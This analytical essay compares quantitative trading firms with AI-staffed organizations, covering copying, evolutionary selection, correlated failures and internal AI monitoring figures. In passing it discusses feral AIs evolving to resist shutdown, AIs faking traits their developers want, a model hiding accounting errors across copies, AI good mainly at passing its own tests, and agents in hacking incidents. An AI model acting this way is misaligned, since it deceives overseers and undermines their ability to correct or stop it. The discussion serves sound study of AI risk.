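In an AI-staffed organization, copies of AI models do most of the work. If the organization's skills sit in model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), prompts (its written instructions) and code, anyone with those files can copy it far more exactly than they could copy a human firm. A trading firm that hires a rival's researcher gets only what that person remembers, whereas someone with an AI-staffed organization's files could reproduce the AI researcher, its colleagues and the habits that none of them wrote down.

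Predictions about AI-staffed companies rest mostly on argument, because large companies don't yet work this way. Trading firms at least provide decades of evidence about what happens when competitors can copy part of what makes a firm good.

### Firms that copy whole teams

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a company staffed by AI in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Today, the need to hire and train people limits how fast a company can grow. An AI firm could pay once to teach a model several academic fields and every detail of the company's systems, then spread that cost over thousands of copies. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

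Patel expects management to change even more. Google's chief executive can't read every customer's message or check every change to the company's code. Copies of an AI chief executive could do both and replace Google's 30,000 middle managers. A central model would then absorb what all the copies had learned.

Gwern argued that companies can't replicate and therefore don't evolve. Patel accepts this and concludes that AI firms, which can replicate, will evolve. He suggests that a firm might give more money and computing power to departments that perform well, much as a multi-manager fund does with its trading teams. In an interview with Gwern, Patel asked whether selection would then act on single models or on whole firms. He answers in his essay that firms will copy whatever group has proven most effective. That fits the trading evidence, in which a signal was often worth little without the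 systems around it.

Patel is "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how AI-staffed firms will work. He also doubts that one firm must take over the economy, because a very large firm's plans can drift from what customers want, and the firm would still need profits and losses to correct them.

### Wild evolution or breeding

Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, draws a more worrying conclusion from the same ability to copy. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues that competition will favor selfish AI agents, meaning those whose behavior helps them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend this.

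Hendrycks's argument starts from Lewontin's conditions. AI agents differ from one another, developers build new ones from old ones, and companies with worse agents copy better ones. Companies also hand over more decisions as the agents prove cheap and reliable. Agents with looser limits then tend to win, because they have more options. An agent told never to break the law can't take an opportunity that is open to an agent told only not to get caught. He concludes that even if some developers build considerate AIs, others will build less considerate ones that outcompete them.

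Whether competition favors the agent that follows rules more loosely depends on enforcement. Suppose breaking a rule earns a firm $10 million and the fine is $50 million. If regulators catch one offense in ten, the firm gains $5 million per offense on average. If they catch three in ten, it loses $5 million on average, and competition favors the agent that obeys the law.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think the conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. Following Godfrey-Smith, they say a process can be more or less Darwinian. In AI development, companies borrow ideas from rivals, so lines of descent become tangled. Engineers often make large changes at once instead of small random ones. Above all, people decide which systems to build and release.

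Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to the breeding of dogs. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring, yet most breeds are gentle, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) sees similar pressure on chatbots, some of which have become so cautious that users find them boring.

Breeding doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could deliberately breed dangerous AI. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral", meaning they copy themselves without supervision and compete for money and computing power. Such AIs could well evolve to resist being switched off.

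One objection is that a clever AI could learn which traits its breeders want and fake them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would already have to be selfish to want to do this, so the objection doesn't explain how selection made it selfish. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, it offers little reassurance if AIs become deceptive for some other reason.

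Trading strategies are also bred, since people choose which ones to run and how much money to give them. Investors rewarded high returns, and funds raised their leverage to produce them, which made the whole group fragile even though no one had asked for that. People can select only for traits they can see, and the danger in a crowded trade was hard to see from one fund's record. The case supports Hendrycks's view that competition can spread harmful traits without anyone intending it. It is not evidence that AI agents will become deceptive, because a trading formula cannot deceive anyone.

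### How much of the work AI does in late 2026

The most detailed figures come from AI developers, which are probably further along than most companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's own research and development its Claude models do. Claude led 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

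About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people received about 50 of them.

These are Anthropic's own numbers. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to rate AI's work.

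In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly because people used it as a research assistant. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive.

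Part of the gap between 12 and 1.9 could come from work that AI doesn't speed up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the bottleneck. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then by Amdahl's law

$$\text{overall speedup}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

With *s* at 12, an overall speedup of 1.9 requires a *p* of only about 52 percent. The gap could also arise because staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or because the 12-fold figure is for the newest model while the 1.9 figure covers a year.

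Anthropic is therefore still a human organization with many AI workers. OpenAI, its main rival, hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

### Comparing the two cases

The right-hand column of the table is partly a forecast.

| | Quantitative trading firm | AI-staffed organization |
|---|---|---|
| Copying fidelity | Exact for programs, poor for what people know | Exact for weights, prompts and code, but not for customers or equipment |
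| Access to the original | Some signals are public, but firms keep many secret | Anyone can rent or download some models, but developers guard their best methods |
| Entry cost | Data, trading systems and credit | Low with a rented model, very high for a firm that trains its own |
| Speed and clarity of feedback | Daily, but noisy | Fast on tests, slow on whether the organization succeeds |
| Effect of copies on one another's returns | Copies of a signal lower its return | Copies lower returns if they compete for the same customers or supplies |
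| Shared suppliers | Lenders, exchanges, data and risk-model vendors | Model developers, data centers, chip makers |
| Who can stop a failing unit | The firm, its investors or its lenders | The owner or the model's supplier, unless the AI has gone feral |

Exact copying helps only those who can get the original. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, gave the same reason in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and added that the details were commercially sensitive. He expected a description of the methods to help rivals even if they never saw the weights. Jane Street had made a similar claim about its Indian options strategy.

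AI also makes published methods easier to copy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. This shows only that the easiest kind of copying has become easier, since much of what an organization does is never published with its code.

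### Copied advantages stop paying

In trading, an advantage shrinks as more firms use it. Published signals lost about half their return, though luck explains part of this. Similar unpublished signals did no better, so rivals may be able to compete away a method's profit without copying it.

Something similar may be happening among AI developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the models of four leading companies had nearly equal ratings in March 2026, ranging from 1,481 to 1,503, when rated by people who compared their answers and weren't tied to one product. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the highest-rated model's answer to the lowest-rated model's about 53 percent of the time. According to the report, competition was shifting to cost, reliability and performance in particular fields. Similar scores don't prove that the companies copied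 one another, because they could have made the same discoveries separately.

This inference also applies to AI-staffed organizations that sell to the same customers and can take on more work. Suppose every accounting firm charges $100 for a task that costs it almost that much, until one firm's AI does it for $60. That firm can keep almost $40 a task. Once rivals copy the AI, they can undercut one another until the price is near $60, so the first firm loses its advantage and customers save about $40 a task. If the law allows only a few firms to do the work, the price may not fall much even after they all copy the AI.

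### Advantage moves to what rivals cannot copy

Even when high-frequency firms all knew the same rule, the fastest won most of the races. Medallion's lead probably also depended on more than its signals. When competitors copy one part of a business, the remaining parts therefore become more important.

Patel expects private knowledge and data to protect AI firms too, once skilled labor no longer does. In his example, if General Motors could clone engineers as good as Tesla's, it would still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving data used to train it.

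The high-frequency races point to another kind of advantage, having more of something than rivals do, and computing power could work this way. The outline of an interview with Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, includes forecasts that two AI developers will soon control most of the world's computing power and that prices will rise if they outbid everyone else. An organization with an exact copy of a rival's AI staff might then be unable to afford to run as many of them.

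The best AI models have so far kept their lead over freely downloadable ones. According to Stanford HAI, the top model with secret weights was 3.3 percent ahead of the top freely downloadable model in March 2026, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024.

This inference applies to organizations staffed by AI only if their work depends on something scarce that rivals can't buy on equal terms. If every organization in an industry can rent the same model, data and computing power, none of them gains a lasting advantage from them, and the supplier may be able to raise its price and take much of the profit. The scarce input could also be people, such as those able to review the AI's work.

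### Similar organizations fail together

The funds that lost money in August 2007 held the same stocks, which did no visible harm until somebody had to sell. Hendrycks mentions a similar danger in farming, where planting different seeds keeps a single disease from wiping out a field.

Suppose ten firms handle payroll, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of an AI fault that stops its work for a week. If the faults are unrelated, a failure will happen in about one year in ten. It will usually affect one firm, and the other nine can take over its urgent work. If all ten firms use the same model and have the same fault, failures will happen in only one year in a hundred, but every firm will stop at once. Each firm fails equally often on average in both cases, but the shared fault does more damage because no other firm can take over the urgent work.

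Using different suppliers may not solve this. In the trading experiments on monoculture, capable models from different companies tended to make the same mistakes.

A common fault is enough to make organizations fail together, as the payroll firms do without making one another worse. A chain of failures like the one in 2007 also requires a way for damage to spread, and the quants spread it through their sales. AI-staffed organizations would need a similar link, such as a shared data center that slows down for everyone when a few customers suddenly need more of it.

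### Harm that no member intended

Each fund that cut its positions in August 2007 had a sensible reason, and none of the funds' trading rules was designed to cause harm. But together the cuts increased the losses the funds were trying to avoid.

AI agents that each follow reasonable instructions could do the same. For example, suppose 100 manufacturers each use 1,000 of a certain part a month, and factories can make 110,000 a month. After news of a possible strike, every manufacturer's purchasing agent orders an extra month's supply. Orders jump to 200,000, and the factories fall 90,000 short. Testing any one agent by itself would not have revealed the problem.

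The condition is that the organizations share a limited resource and each bears only part of the harm it causes. Boudry and Friederich discuss the airline industry, where firms bear much more of it. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid an airline that crashes and regulators punish it. By contrast, a fund that sells in a hurry usually doesn't pay for the losses it causes other funds.

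Boudry and Friederich also say that AI may be harder to regulate than flying, because it has many more uses and even its engineers don't fully understand it. A regulator trying to prevent this kind of harm would need to consider how many organizations are likely to do the same thing at once, as well as whether each one's AI is safe.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A trading signal loses value when more firms use it, but many production methods don't. If a hospital finds a better way to schedule operations, the method will work as well in the thousandth hospital as in the first. Trading strategies stay varied partly because of frequency-dependent selection, which favors rare strategies. A scheduling method doesn't work better because it is rare, so nothing similar would stop every hospital from adopting the same one. AI-staffed organizations could therefore become more alike in how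 they work than trading firms did. They would still have a reason to sell different products if they were competing for the same customers.

Trading profit is also an unusually quick measure of success. Selection improves a new generation only if somebody has found out which earlier versions did better. That could slow the evolution of AI, which Hendrycks expects to be quick because many generations could pass in minutes. An organization could produce a new version of its AI staff every hour, but if it takes a year to learn which version earns more, selection by profit can happen only once a year.

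The organization would have to choose among the other versions using its own tests, and might end up with AI that is good mainly at passing them. Hendrycks notes that a product can spread just by appearing useful. Gwern points out that people become experts through repeated practice when they get quick feedback on objective results and the environment is stable. Trading provides the practice and the feedback, although rivals keep changing the environment. Running a whole company provides much less practice, feedback and stability.

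Exact copies could partly make up for slow feedback. A company with 200 identical branches could change one instruction in half of them and compare the results. If the branches' results are unrelated, this comparison is ten times as precise as comparing one branch with another. A trading firm can't easily do this, because copies of its strategy trade in the same market and affect one another's profits.

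A copied signal only predicts returns, but a copied AI workforce may also bring aims and a culture. Each copy would treat customers, follow rules and report its own mistakes much as the original did. A model that hides small accounting errors could do so in every office that uses it, while a human accountant with the same habit affects only their own work. If somebody noticed the problem, a correction would spread just as easily.

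Patel thinks an AI firm would avoid the usual conflicts between employees and the company, because copies of one mind would share its purpose. That is an advantage only if the purpose is the one the owners wanted. Patel expects a worse conflict between the AI running the firm and its shareholders, who would know far less than the AI. The concern has some basis in practice, since The Indian Express reports that AI agents were behind several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026.

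Exact copying also removes variation, as in Yudkowsky's example of tiny machines that can't evolve. Hendrycks cites Fisher's theorem that the rate of adaptation is proportional to variation. In the earlier example for the Price equation, half the capital grew by 10 percent a year and the other half didn't grow. Selection alone raises average growth from 5 percent to about 5.24 percent in a year. If everyone instead copies the better method at once, and it works equally well for all, average growth rises to 10 percent. But every organization is then the same, so selection can't improve them further.

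New variation would then have to come from people or AIs who deliberately change the copies. Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks doesn't make clear where AI's variation will come from, and they cite most computer viruses as things that copy themselves well but don't vary. An AI-staffed organization could run several different versions of itself to find improvements and to keep them from all failing together. Until conditions change, though, most versions will probably earn less than the best one, and a manager who wants to save money will be tempted to replace them with copies of it.
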